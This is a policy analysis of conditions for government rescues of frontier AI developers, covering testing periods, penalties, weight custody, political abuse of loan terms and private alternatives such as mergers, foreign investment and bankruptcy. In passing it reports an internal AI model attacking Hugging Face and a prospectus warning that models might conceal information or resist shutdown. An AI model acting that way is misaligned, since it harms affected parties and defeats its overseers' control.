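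How much progress a company loses during the wait depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If the model would make research 25% faster, a company that waits 75 days loses about 19 days of progress. If it would double the speed, the company loses 75 days. The limit therefore slows a company most when AI is accelerating its research most, which is when people need extra time to check the results and when the company has the strongest reason to cheat.

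A developer could describe the work as product engineering, or release a series of models that each fall just short of "significantly" more capable than the last. Evaluators could trace which model wrote a piece of research code, but Khan notes that the field has no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies wrote in July 2026 that the world lacked the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development.

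Amodei's fifth principle is broader and would let the authorities block the training or use of models whose capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) think his plan is too weak, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

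Amodei meant these limits for every frontier developer. As conditions of a rescue, they would slow only the borrower, which could lose customers to its rivals and become less likely to repay. Officials could instead require the borrower to agree in advance to any limit that also covers its main competitors.

Rewarding companies for moving away from dangerous research might also work better than banning it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for dangerous automated research and encouraging companies that cross them to move resources to safer work. A lender could encourage a borrower to do this by offering a lower interest rate.

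### Safety spending, board seats and vetoes

A minimum safety budget is easy to evade. Suppose a developer has a research budget of $5 billion, spends $300 million of it on safety, and must raise that to 10% of the budget. Instead of spending another $200 million on safety research, it could relabel $200 million of existing work on spam filters and software reliability as safety research.

Staff numbers are slightly easier to check than spending. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others. But a company can relabel existing teams as safety teams, just as it can relabel existing spending. Officials would do better to require companies to give outside testers a fixed amount of computing power, because the testers would notice if they didn't get it.

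A government director would get information and a vote. But the ignition-switch case at GM suggests that the director might hear of a problem no sooner than the rest of the board. The company's own board committee under the White House accord has the same weakness. A director also has a duty to the company, which may conflict with warning the public.

A golden share like the one in US Steel, but limited to safety, would avoid some of these problems. The government could use it to block the release of a model that had failed an agreed test, or the sale of model weights to an unapproved buyer. The share would have little effect on the company until the government used it, although new investors might demand a higher return because of it. The developer could try to avoid a veto by calling a release a preview, so the contract should define a release by the number of outside users.

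The agency that oversees testing should hold the share. If the lending agency held it, the officials deciding whether to block a product would also be counting on revenue from that product to repay the agency's loan.

### Custody of the weights in a bankruptcy

A failed developer's model weights may be its most valuable asset, and creditors will want the highest price for them. The government can block some foreign buyers on national security grounds, but it might have no such power over a careless American buyer. Meanwhile, security staff may leave, and perhaps nobody will know how many copies of the weights exist.

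Officials should arrange for an independent custodian to hold an encrypted copy and backup keys from the day of the rescue, rather than wait until the company fails. Under US bankruptcy law, courts generally do not enforce a contract term that takes property away from a company because it has filed for bankruptcy. The company can still use its own copy, and the custodian needs only secure storage and a small staff.

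The government should also take the weights as collateral. As a secured creditor, it could object to a sale and bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. If it won, it could resell the weights only to a buyer that accepted the same security and testing duties, or keep them in secure storage.

A developer could get around custody by keeping an unregistered copy. It could also use the protected model's answers to train a smaller model with many of the same abilities, a method called distillation. The inventory therefore has to include distilled models.

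### AI Now's public-benefit conditions

The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, wants enforceable conditions on all federal support for data centers, from loans to tax breaks. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* lists many conditions on money, energy and labor.

| Subject | Main demand |
|---|---|
| Clawbacks | Automatic and in proportion to the breach |
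| Share buybacks | None for a set period |
| Executive pay | No more than $5 million a year, including shares, until strong data-center rules are in place |
| Energy | Data centers pay all the costs of serving them and use only renewable power |
| Labor | Living wages, local hiring and neutrality toward unions |
| Disclosure | The names of all owners, operators and financiers, with monthly reports on water and energy and yearly reports on jobs |

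AI Now's demands mainly concern what data centers do to workers, electricity customers and nearby communities. They do not include model testing, embedded evaluators or weight security, so developers could meet all of them and still release dangerous models.

Two of AI Now's ideas would still be useful in a safety contract. The institute would not accept a company's own word as proof of compliance. It would also apply limits and disclosure duties to the parent company and all its special-purpose vehicles together, so that a developer could not escape them by moving a project into a new subsidiary.

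Adding the whole list to a safety contract would be unwise, because the company will concede only so much in return for the rescue and each demand uses up some of that. The pay limit applies even to companies that finance a data center, and a large bank would probably withdraw rather than cut its executives' pay to $5 million.

AI Now says that its conditions should not become an excuse for more federal funding. It wants to repeal the industry's subsidies first.

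### The penalty problem

In the example from the section on US law, a developer was $4 billion short. Suppose the government has lent it $3 billion so far and would recover 40% of that in a bankruptcy. Calling in the loan would bankrupt the company and cost taxpayers $1.8 billion, so the government could not credibly threaten to do so over a late report.

A useful penalty has to hurt the company's owners and managers without causing the company to fail. The table assumes that the developer's shares are worth $20 billion after the rescue and that $1 billion of the loan remains unpaid.

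| Penalty | Immediate effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back the next payment | The company has to manage without $1 billion | It has no force after the last payment, and a long delay could cause a default |
| Add two points of interest | The company pays $60 million more a year | The company may treat it as a fee for breaking the rule, or refinance sooner |
| Issue warrants on 2% of the shares at almost no cost | Shareholders lose about $400 million | The warrants are worthless if the shares are |
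| Claw back 10% of the aid | The company owes $300 million | It may not have the cash |

Warrants are the best of these penalties for a serious breach in the first years, because they take no cash out of a weak company and they cost managers money if they own shares. A clawback works better later, once the company has money again. The contract can let the government set the amount when the breach occurs and collect it over several years. AI Now cites a federal rule under which chip manufacturers that do forbidden research with certain foreign organizations may have to return up to the full amount of their aid.

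Rewarding a developer for meeting safety conditions avoids the problem of threatening a fragile borrower. The developer could earn back some of the government's warrants by passing safety tests, much as Fiat earned a larger stake in Chrysler by meeting milestones.

Detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If hiding an incident saves a developer $150 million in sales and the chance of discovery is one in four, the penalty has to exceed $600 million to deter this, so the $400 million in warrants would not be enough. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a penalty of just over $300 million would be enough.

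The safety duties would need a separate contract, with a fixed term and its own damages, to remain in force after an early repayment like the banks'. American courts may refuse to enforce damages meant as punishment rather than as a reasonable estimate of harm, so fines set by Congress would be more reliable. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed fines that are linked to worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

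The contract should also bar the developer from selling or licensing its weights unless the buyer accepts the same duties. A bankruptcy court might still let a buyer take the weights free of that promise. A statute that imposes the duties on anyone who operates a frontier model would be safer, because it would bind the buyer directly.

### A sample term sheet

The following terms are for the same invented developer. They assume that Congress has provided the money and authorized safety conditions and fines.

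| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Loan | $4 billion for five years: $2 billion at signing, $1 billion after four months and $1 billion after eight |
| Before the first payment | Existing test results, a signed contract with an approved assessor, and an inventory of all weights |
| Testing | The assessor gets each new frontier model 30 days before release, and an inconclusive result adds up to 30 days |
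| Veto | The government can block a release only if the model fails a listed test |
| Evaluators | Twelve people with access to listed systems, including internal messages and incident logs |
| Incidents | A report within 72 hours, including incidents with unreleased models and any unauthorized copy of the weights |
| Small breach | The next payment waits until the company corrects the problem |
| Serious breach | Warrants on 2% of the shares, and two extra points of interest until the company corrects the problem |
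| Calling in the loan | Only for deliberately hiding a major incident or moving weights to an unapproved owner |
| Duration | Testing, reporting and custody last seven years, even if the company repays early, and bind any buyer of the weights |
| Fine after repayment | $15 million for each day that an untested model is on the market |

Six months after signing, the developer has received $3 billion. It gives the assessor a new model to test, but ten days later a rival launches a similar product, and the developer releases its model the same day. By skipping the last 20 days of testing, it gains about $200 million in revenue, at $10 million a day.

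The release is public, so the breach is easy to prove. The government receives warrants worth about $400 million, twice the revenue the company gained. The extra interest comes to only about $5 million a month, which would not have deterred the company. The government will hold back the final $1 billion, due in two months, until the assessor has finished.

If the model passes, the developer gets the rest of its loan, but the government keeps the warrants because the developer still breached the conditions by releasing the model early. If the model fails a listed test, the developer has to withdraw it. The developer might refuse, betting that the government would rather pay the final $1 billion than lose most of the first $3 billion. Officials could credibly withhold the money only if they had already arranged for another company to take over the developer's customers and weights. Otherwise,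 they would probably give in, perhaps by accepting a release to fewer customers.

Suppose instead that the developer repays the whole loan in its third year and then releases an untested model. The only financial penalty left is the fine of $15 million a day, which works because it exceeds the extra $10 million a day the model earns. If a later model earned $40 million a day, the company could pay the fine and keep selling. Congress would therefore do better to set the fine as a share of revenue and let a court order the model off the market.

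## How rescue conditions can serve political ends

Officials who can withhold $1 billion because a developer skipped a safety test can also withhold it for other reasons. They choose which company to save and what it must do in return. They may acquire a financial interest in its growth or protect it from its rivals.

### Choosing which company to save

The best evidence of favoritism comes from the 2008 bank rescues. In *The politics of government investment*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) tested whether politically connected banks were more likely to get money from the Capital Purchase Program. Regulators did not disclose who had applied, so they used company filings and press releases to determine which of 537 listed firms, about 90% of those eligible, had done so. About 80% of eligible firms had applied, and connected firms were no more likely to apply than others.

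Duchin and Sosyura then looked at which applications regulators approved, controlling for firm size, financial condition and the other criteria regulators said they used. The table shows the estimates from the version they circulated in November 2011. One standard deviation is a typical difference between firms.

| Political connection | Increase in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| A director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator | 9.1 percentage points |
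| Lobbying higher by one standard deviation | 7.6 percentage points |
| Headquarters in the district of a House member on a key finance committee | 6.3 percentage points |
| Campaign contributions higher by one standard deviation | 5.0 percentage points |

Connected banks did worse than other recipients after they got the money. Compared with the least connected 25% of recipients, return on assets at the most connected 25% fell by 0.2 percentage points a quarter and stock returns by 1.4 points, although the two groups had performed about equally before. This is evidence against an innocent explanation for why connections helped, which is that a director who used to work at the Treasury may be good at explaining a bank's finances and so help officials make better choices. If that were the reason, connected banks should have done well.

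Connected banks might also have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture. To check this, Duchin and Sosyura tested connections that should have been useless, such as donations to candidates who lost and lobbying of agencies with no role in the program. These had little effect on approval. Some doubt remains, but favoritism fits the results better than the alternatives. *Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* also found that politically active banks were more likely to receive aid.

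The bank program had hundreds of recipients, but an AI rescue might involve only one or two developers. That would give officials more discretion and leave outsiders with too few cases to detect a pattern. Officials could also punish a company by refusing to rescue it. Such a refusal would be very hard to challenge, because they could always argue that the company did not deserve public money.

### Choosing what the company must do

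The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what the government can do to a developer that does not need its money. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

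The talks failed. On March 3, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, used two laws to label Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk and bar them from military contracts (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts.

In August a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon on one of the laws and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That law covers only the risk that an adversary will compromise a military system. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other law, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that this law covers manipulation by "any person",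 even without hostile intent. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements on AI safety. By mid-November Anthropic was contesting the ruling.

The Pentagon had a serious argument, because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the court accepted that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. Many people would also prefer that elected officials, not a company, decide how the military uses a lawful tool. But Anthropic was defending limits on dangerous uses of its models, and a rescue could give officials the power to remove such limits as well as add them.

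As a customer, the Pentagon could stop using Claude and tell its contractors to stop using it in their military work. It could not make Anthropic give up the two limits, and Anthropic could afford to refuse because the whole contract was worth about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that depended on the emergency loan in the previous section's term sheet would be in a much weaker position. If officials had made the final $1 billion conditional on accepting all lawful uses, the company might have had to choose between its limits and bankruptcy. The demand would also have been harder to challenge in court if the company had already agreed to it in the loan contract.

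The administration has also made demands about the political slant of AI systems. In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order covers federal purchases and acknowledges that the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately. A developer can therefore offer agencies a separate version and leave its public model unchanged.

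A lender could try to extend the same demand to the model everyone uses, because the loan supports the whole company. A requirement to avoid certain political opinions might well be unconstitutional (see the section on US law). But to challenge it, the developer would have to sue the lender it depends on to survive, and its managers might prefer to change the model quietly.

An openly political condition would attract attention, so officials who wanted to influence a model's opinions might find a vague safety condition more useful. A promise to prevent "harmful misinformation", for example, could mean nearly opposite things under successive presidents. A test of whether the model gives instructions for making a dangerous virus leaves much less room for interpretation.

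### Profiting from the company's growth

A government that owns shares in a company it regulates loses money whenever it delays one of the company's products. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares this to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Cato counts federal stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

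The government's potential losses from delaying a single developer's release seem too small to matter. If the government owns 10% of a developer worth $20 billion and a delay cuts that value by 2%, it loses $40 million, which is very little compared with the harm a dangerous model could do. A private shareholder with the same stake would have a stronger reason to oppose the delay, because they would bear only a tiny part of that harm.

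Politicians may give more weight to a visible fall in a share price than to an accident that a delay prevented, since nobody can point to an accident that never happened. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that Trump regularly mentions the gains on the government's Intel stake. Those gains had reached $27 billion on paper by April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. A president who takes credit for such gains will be reluctant to let a regulator reverse them.

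A public owner may also care more about control than profit. It might accept a lower return in exchange for a factory in an important state, a model the military can use freely, or a chief executive it likes. Such a government could also be stricter about safety than any private owner, because it could delay a dangerous model whatever the cost.

Officials who mainly want profit will probably regulate the company too lightly, while those who mainly want control may regulate it selectively, treating managers who cooperate more leniently than those who do not. The danger of selective regulation seems greater with the current administration, partly because of its treatment of Nvidia.

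### Nvidia and its chief executive

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026. He had acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of helping China obtain Nvidia's chips. Officials also suspected that she had links to Chinese intelligence. Huang later told House investigators that he did not believe she had such links and that he had not shared confidential information with her, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

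The administration did not defend Nvidia at first. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if the company were a bank, "a lot of the executives would be removed" (Ma, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank*). He also said that his department and three others had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, but that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department (Mollman, 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*).

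Nvidia's board rejected Huang's offer to return. Over the following weekend, Vice President JD Vance urged the directors to reconsider, and Trump publicly called for Huang's reinstatement. On Monday, November 23, the board voted unanimously to take him back. Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump as saying afterward, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

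According to Zeteo's *Trump ‘Made It A Priority’ to Get Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Reinstated*, Nvidia said in its announcement that the board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that Huang posed no national security risk. The government's intervention very probably mattered, because the directors had turned Huang down only days earlier. But Trump likes to take credit, and the directors also had a business reason to reinstate Huang, since Nvidia's shares rose 31% that day.

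The government had no stake in Nvidia and had lent it nothing, but it controlled where Nvidia could sell its most advanced chips. Senior officials vouched for Nvidia's head while the company was at the center of an open federal investigation into whether some of those chips had reached China through Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump did say Nvidia should continue its internal review of export compliance.

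On the day of the vote, Trump told CNBC that he would have loved a federal stake in Nvidia but was worried about insider trading. *Trump cites his own Nvidia stock as a reason* interprets that worry as a reference to Trump's own Nvidia shares, worth at least $12 million in his latest disclosure. The White House says independent managers make all his investment decisions. A day later, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for a stake. In early December, officials told the news outlet Semafor to take the idea seriously, although nobody had yet raised it with Nvidia.

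Bessent's position is less clear. *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) presents him as an opponent of a federal stake in Nvidia but does not date his objection. In August 2025 he had said a stake was "not on the table" because Nvidia did not need financial support (BNN Bloomberg, *US not eyeing stake in Nvidia, Treasury Secretary Bessent says*, 2025). That is a reason not to rescue Nvidia rather than an objection to public ownership in general, and in the same interview he suggested that the government might take stakes in shipbuilding.

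Nvidia regained about $1 trillion of market value on November 23. A 10% federal stake would have gained roughly $100 billion that day, and could have lost as much if the Commerce Department had found serious export violations. A financial conflict of interest that large is not trivial, even for the US government.

### Protecting the company from rivals

Strict safety conditions can eventually help the company that has to meet them. Suppose outside evaluators, testing and security cost any company $60 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.6% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 30% for a start-up with $200 million. While the conditions bind only the rescued company, its rivals have the advantage. If Congress later applies them to everyone, start-ups suffer most, and the rescued company has already used public money to prepare.

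The rescued company therefore has a selfish reason to lobby for extending the rules to its rivals. Wider rules may still be justified, since the rivals' models may be just as dangerous. Congress can protect most start-ups by applying the rules only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, as California does.

Public backing also makes borrowing cheaper. In the neocloud example, the guaranteed company pays 5% interest on $10 billion. A more cautious competitor without a guarantee pays 8%, which adds $300 million a year on a loan of the same size. Customers may also prefer the guaranteed company because they expect the government to rescue it again. The cautious company could lose business to a rival that got into trouble by borrowing too much.

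Officials can also help a favored company through regulation. *Politics and Finance*, a research review by Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025), concludes that political influence helps banks obtain lenient treatment from regulators. In AI, officials could also treat a rescued company's competitors harshly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that, after the September ruling, the government may be able to exclude other American suppliers whose limits on use conflict with its needs. If the government owned the 5% of OpenAI that Altman offered, excluding Anthropic could send military contracts to a company it partly owned. Officials might still have a sound security reason for the exclusion, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they did.

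### How well the safeguards work

No safeguard deals with all four problems.

| Safeguard | Favoritism in choosing a company | Political conditions | Financial interest | Unfair advantage over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms fixed in statute | Some protection | Strong protection | Strong, if the law bans or caps stakes | Depends on who influences the law |
| Independent board | Some protection | Some protection | Some protection | Some protection |
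| Non-voting shares | None | Little | None | None |
| Published contracts | Some, if officials also publish rejected applications | Only against written demands | None | Some protection |
| Court review | Very little | Some, but slow | Very little | Little |
| End date | None | Limits how long they last | Strong, if the government has to sell | Some protection |

A statute could list the permitted safety conditions and forbid demands about political opinions, the choice of executives or the military's use of a model. Officials could not then add an "all lawful purposes" clause to a loan agreement. But members of Congress also favor particular businesses. Duchin and Sosyura cite press reports that lawmakers changed the text of the 2008 legislation to save weak banks in their own states. In 2009, after the carmakers' rescue, Congress also intervened to help their dealers.

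An independent board would somewhat reduce the White House's control over the loan. The federal board that oversaw Chrysler's rescue in 1980 had three members, and the president could not fire two of them at will: the Federal Reserve chairman and the Comptroller General. Congress probably could not copy that design today. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General may not carry out executive functions because Congress can remove him. The Court has also narrowed Congress's power to protect other officials from dismissal. Even a formally independent board can give in to pressure, as Nvidia's directors apparently did.

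A board can also be too close to the companies it judges. In the bank study, directors who had worked for the agencies that ran the program had the largest effect. A law could bar a developer for several years from hiring anyone who worked on its rescue. It could also limit lobbying over applications, as the Treasury did in January 2009.

Non-voting shares provide the least protection against political use of a rescue. The government's Intel stake is passive, yet officials still have a reason to want Intel's shares to rise. The government owned no Nvidia shares and still got the chief executive it wanted. Giving up votes would also rule out a golden share for safety decisions.

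A published contract shows what a company agreed to but not how officials got it to agree. According to Intel board documents that Primack describes, which became public through a shareholder lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the company received advice that "rejection will have consequences". None of this appeared in the public contract. Officials should therefore also publish a record of their contacts with the company and the names of the applicants they rejected, so that researchers do not have to reconstruct that list years later.

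The Anthropic case shows the limits of court review. The company waited almost six months for its first final ruling and nearly seven for the second. A borrower with a few weeks of cash could go bankrupt before any judge heard its case. Anthropic won in one court, but as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes, the government "only had to win once". The appeals court interpreted ambiguous parts of the law in the government's favor because the case involved national security. It also excused the Pentagon for skipping steps that the law requires before a company can be excluded.

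The simplest way to limit the government's financial interest is to set an end date. Congress could require officials to sell any shares within three years, while the testing duties last for seven. But if the company still needs help at the deadline, it would have to negotiate an extension, and officials could demand a political favor in return.

### Leaving room for new dangers

A strict statute would prevent some abuses, but it would also stop honest officials from responding to dangers that Congress had not foreseen. Suppose the law let officials require tests only of models that a developer was about to release. After an internal OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in 2026, officials could not have required a rescued developer to test its internal models. They would have had to ask Congress for a new law or persuade the company to agree.

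Congress could let officials add a test for up to 90 days in an emergency if outside evaluators confirmed the danger in writing. The test would have to apply to every rescued developer with a comparable model. Officials could delay a release until the developer completed the test, but they could not use the emergency power to change the developer's managers, the political views in its models' output or the uses it permits.

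Even this narrow power could be abused. At $10 million of lost revenue a day, a 90-day delay would cost the developer $900 million, and the threat of a delay might be enough to win a political concession. The loss would be smaller if the company could keep selling the model to a limited group of customers during the test or get a quick hearing before a judge. Requiring the evaluators' consent would also make abuse harder, but they might hesitate when the evidence was incomplete and let a dangerous model through.

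How much freedom officials should have depends on which mistake would be worse. A missed danger could do far more harm than an unfair delay, which is a good reason to include an emergency power. But the administration that excluded Anthropic and pressed Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive could also use that power. Congress should therefore give officials broad power to order tests but very little other power.

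## What happens if the money comes from somewhere else

A company that raises money elsewhere, as Boeing did in 2020, avoids both the safety conditions and any political demands attached to a government rescue. The government still has some influence over private rescues, because it reviews large mergers and foreign investments and can appear in bankruptcy court. But Congress created these powers for other purposes, and using them to impose safety terms on a frontier developer is untested.

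| Source of money | What the government can still do |
|---|---|
| A larger technology company | Sue to stop the merger, or settle on terms |
| A foreign state investor | Block the investment, or require security measures |
| A supplier | Very little, unless it controls the supplier's exports |
| Existing lenders, through a debt exchange | Almost nothing |
| New shareholders | Make the company disclose what matters to investors |
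| Lenders and buyers in bankruptcy | Lend, bid, or object to a sale |

### A sale to a larger company

Google, Microsoft or Amazon could buy a failing developer and pay its computing bills out of their other profits. Before a large purchase, both companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days. Either agency can demand more documents, which often adds months, and can ask a court to stop the deal. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids purchases that may substantially lessen competition, so a merger between two frontier developers would be an obvious one to challenge.

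A developer that is out of cash has a possible defense if it can show that it cannot pay its debts, could not reorganize in bankruptcy, and has looked in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. Courts rarely accept this defense. A developer that could prove all three points would also be a strong candidate for a government rescue, since it would have shown that it had no better offer.

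Merger settlements normally protect competition, for example by making the buyer sell a division. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a court-approved settlement can require more than a judge could have ordered after a trial, as long as it stays within the general scope of the case and serves the purpose of the law behind it. A promise to keep licensing models to rivals would easily meet those conditions, but a promise to let outsiders check whether models can help people make biological weapons probably would not. The agencies could argue that developers compete partly on safety and that the merger would end this competition, but no court has ruled on this.

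Companies eager to close a deal may accept such terms anyway. In 2025 the FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic after Omnicom agreed not to steer clients' advertising away from publishers because of their political views. The FTC presented this as protection against collusion, though the connection to the merger was loose. An official with the same freedom to set loosely related conditions could use it to require safety tests or to extract political favors.

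A buyer can avoid most of the review by hiring a company's staff and licensing its models instead of buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Buyers do not have to notify the agencies when they hire people, and they generally do not have to when they take a nonexclusive license. British regulators decided they could treat the Inflection deal as a merger, then cleared it. American agencies could also sue over such a deal, but by then the staff would probably have moved.

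A failed developer's models could become less secure if another company hires most of its technical staff and gets a copy of the weights. The old company may keep its own copy with few people left to guard it. Congress could address this risk by requiring notification whenever a company hires most of a frontier developer's technical staff.

### Foreign state investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury secretary chairs, reviews foreign purchases that could threaten national security. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to secret technical information. A fund that buys 5% of a developer and takes none of these rights can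 usually avoid review.

Foreign lenders can avoid review even more easily, because CFIUS generally does not review an ordinary loan until a default makes it likely that the lender will take control. CFIUS would therefore probably not review the sovereign wealth fund's loan in the neocloud example at signing, even though the fund's offer more than halved the government's bargaining room.

Where CFIUS has authority, the companies face up to 45 days of review, 45 more of investigation and 15 for the president to decide. The president can block the deal, and courts cannot review the finding that it threatens national security. A developer with a month of cash left therefore has good reason to accept a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the companies promise to reduce the risk. The agreement can bar the investor from accessing the technology, require a government-approved security officer,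 and make the company pay for an outside auditor.

The penalties are much larger than those in state AI laws. CFIUS can impose a fine as high as the value of the transaction for a breach of a recent agreement, so a breach involving a $4 billion investment could lead to a fine of that size. The largest fine it had announced by 2024 was $60 million, against T-Mobile, for failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorized access to data. An agreement can also last as long as the foreign investor owns its stake, so the company can't end it by repaying a loan.

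The terms have to address a risk that the foreign investment creates. Protecting model weights from the investor clearly qualifies. Testing whether a model helps users make weapons is harder to justify, because the model would be just as dangerous under American owners. Officials could reply that the foreign money pays for the training, but that argument is also untested. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump also called for fewer open-ended agreements and favored specific actions that companies can complete within a fixed time. That would rule out years of evaluation.

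### Suppliers and existing lenders

Suppliers may be the fastest source of help, since they lose sales when a customer fails. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* reports that one of Anthropic's equipment leases requires about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or $6.3 billion a quarter if the payments are even. The equipment's owner could give Anthropic more relief by postponing one quarter's rent than the $4 billion loan in the sample term sheet would, and it would not need a regulator's approval.

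A chip supplier that funds an AI company is likely to ask for shares, higher prices later or a promise to keep buying its products. It has little reason to ask for a safety test that could delay a model, because a successful model uses more chips. The government could use export controls to press Nvidia, as it has before, to support only customers that accept testing. But export law is a poor legal basis for this, since the customers and their chips may never leave the United States.

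In a debt exchange, lenders accept shares or later repayment in place of what the company owes them. The government has no role unless it is one of the lenders. The main obstacle, as with Chrysler's creditors in 1979, is that each lender wants the others to take the loss. For most publicly sold American bonds, the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 prevents a majority of bondholders from cutting the payments owed to one who refuses.

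Exchanging debt for shares would help a neocloud more than a developer. CoreWeave's quarterly interest of $846 million was four times its operating income. If lenders swapped 25% of its debt for shares, and that debt carried average interest, the company would save about $210 million a quarter, but its interest would still be three times its operating income. A developer that cannot pay next month's computing bill needs new cash, which an exchange does not provide.

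### Anthropic's share sale

A company that investors trust can raise money by selling only a small part of itself. In late October 2026, when Anthropic published its plans to list on the Nasdaq, some investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, it could raise $4 billion by selling less than 0.3% of the company. A struggling developer worth $16 billion would have to give new investors a fifth of the company to raise as much.

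The price can also change quickly. Saini and Wang reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that investors had valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, and that turbulent markets had led other companies to postpone their listings. Anthropic still went ahead in November, but a share sale is least reliable in an industry-wide slump, when a developer is most likely to need one.

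A company that sells shares to the public must publish audited accounts and describe its main risks, and buyers can sue over important omissions. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* counts about 94 pages of risks in the filing. Anthropic warned that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, and that its models might try to conceal information or resist being shut down.

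Officials preparing a rescue would find Anthropic's accounts more useful than the warnings. Of the $80.7 billion net loss Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, about $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, mostly because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. Its operations brought in about $3.9 billion of cash during the same period, so it would concede far less for public money than the net loss suggests. The accounts also show weaknesses, such as reliance on five customers for about a quarter of revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

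As a listed company, Anthropic must report its results every quarter and disclose certain events within four business days. These include a cyberattack, once the company decides it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The theft of its model weights would probably be material, but a test showing that an unreleased model could help make a weapon might not be, if the company expected no effect on its finances. The Securities and Exchange Commission can demand documents, as it did from Lockheed in the 1970s, but its job is to protect investors.

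Holders of the public shares can do little to change how Anthropic is run. A company controlled by the seven founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most questions, and a trust whose five members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. If fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears. Until then, the founders' company could outvote a government that bought ordinary shares on most questions, just as it could any other investor.

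Shareholders can still sell, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares. Many will want faster growth, but a pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies has more reason to want caution, because an AI disaster would damage its other investments. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This gives them a legal defense if they delay a profitable model, but it does not require them to delay one.

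### A frontier developer in bankruptcy

If a developer cannot find money anywhere else, it can file for bankruptcy under chapter 11. No frontier developer has done this, so a judge would have to settle several questions for the first time.

The existing managers normally stay in charge. The judge can replace them with a trustee for fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement. The US Trustee, the arm of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, can ask the judge to do this or to appoint an examiner, an outsider who investigates the company. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the judge in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to appoint an examiner because the US Trustee had asked for one and the company's debts were large enough. An examiner could investigate whether an AI developer's managers had hidden a dangerous test result. The government might learn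 this without lending the company money, although nobody has used an examiner for AI safety.

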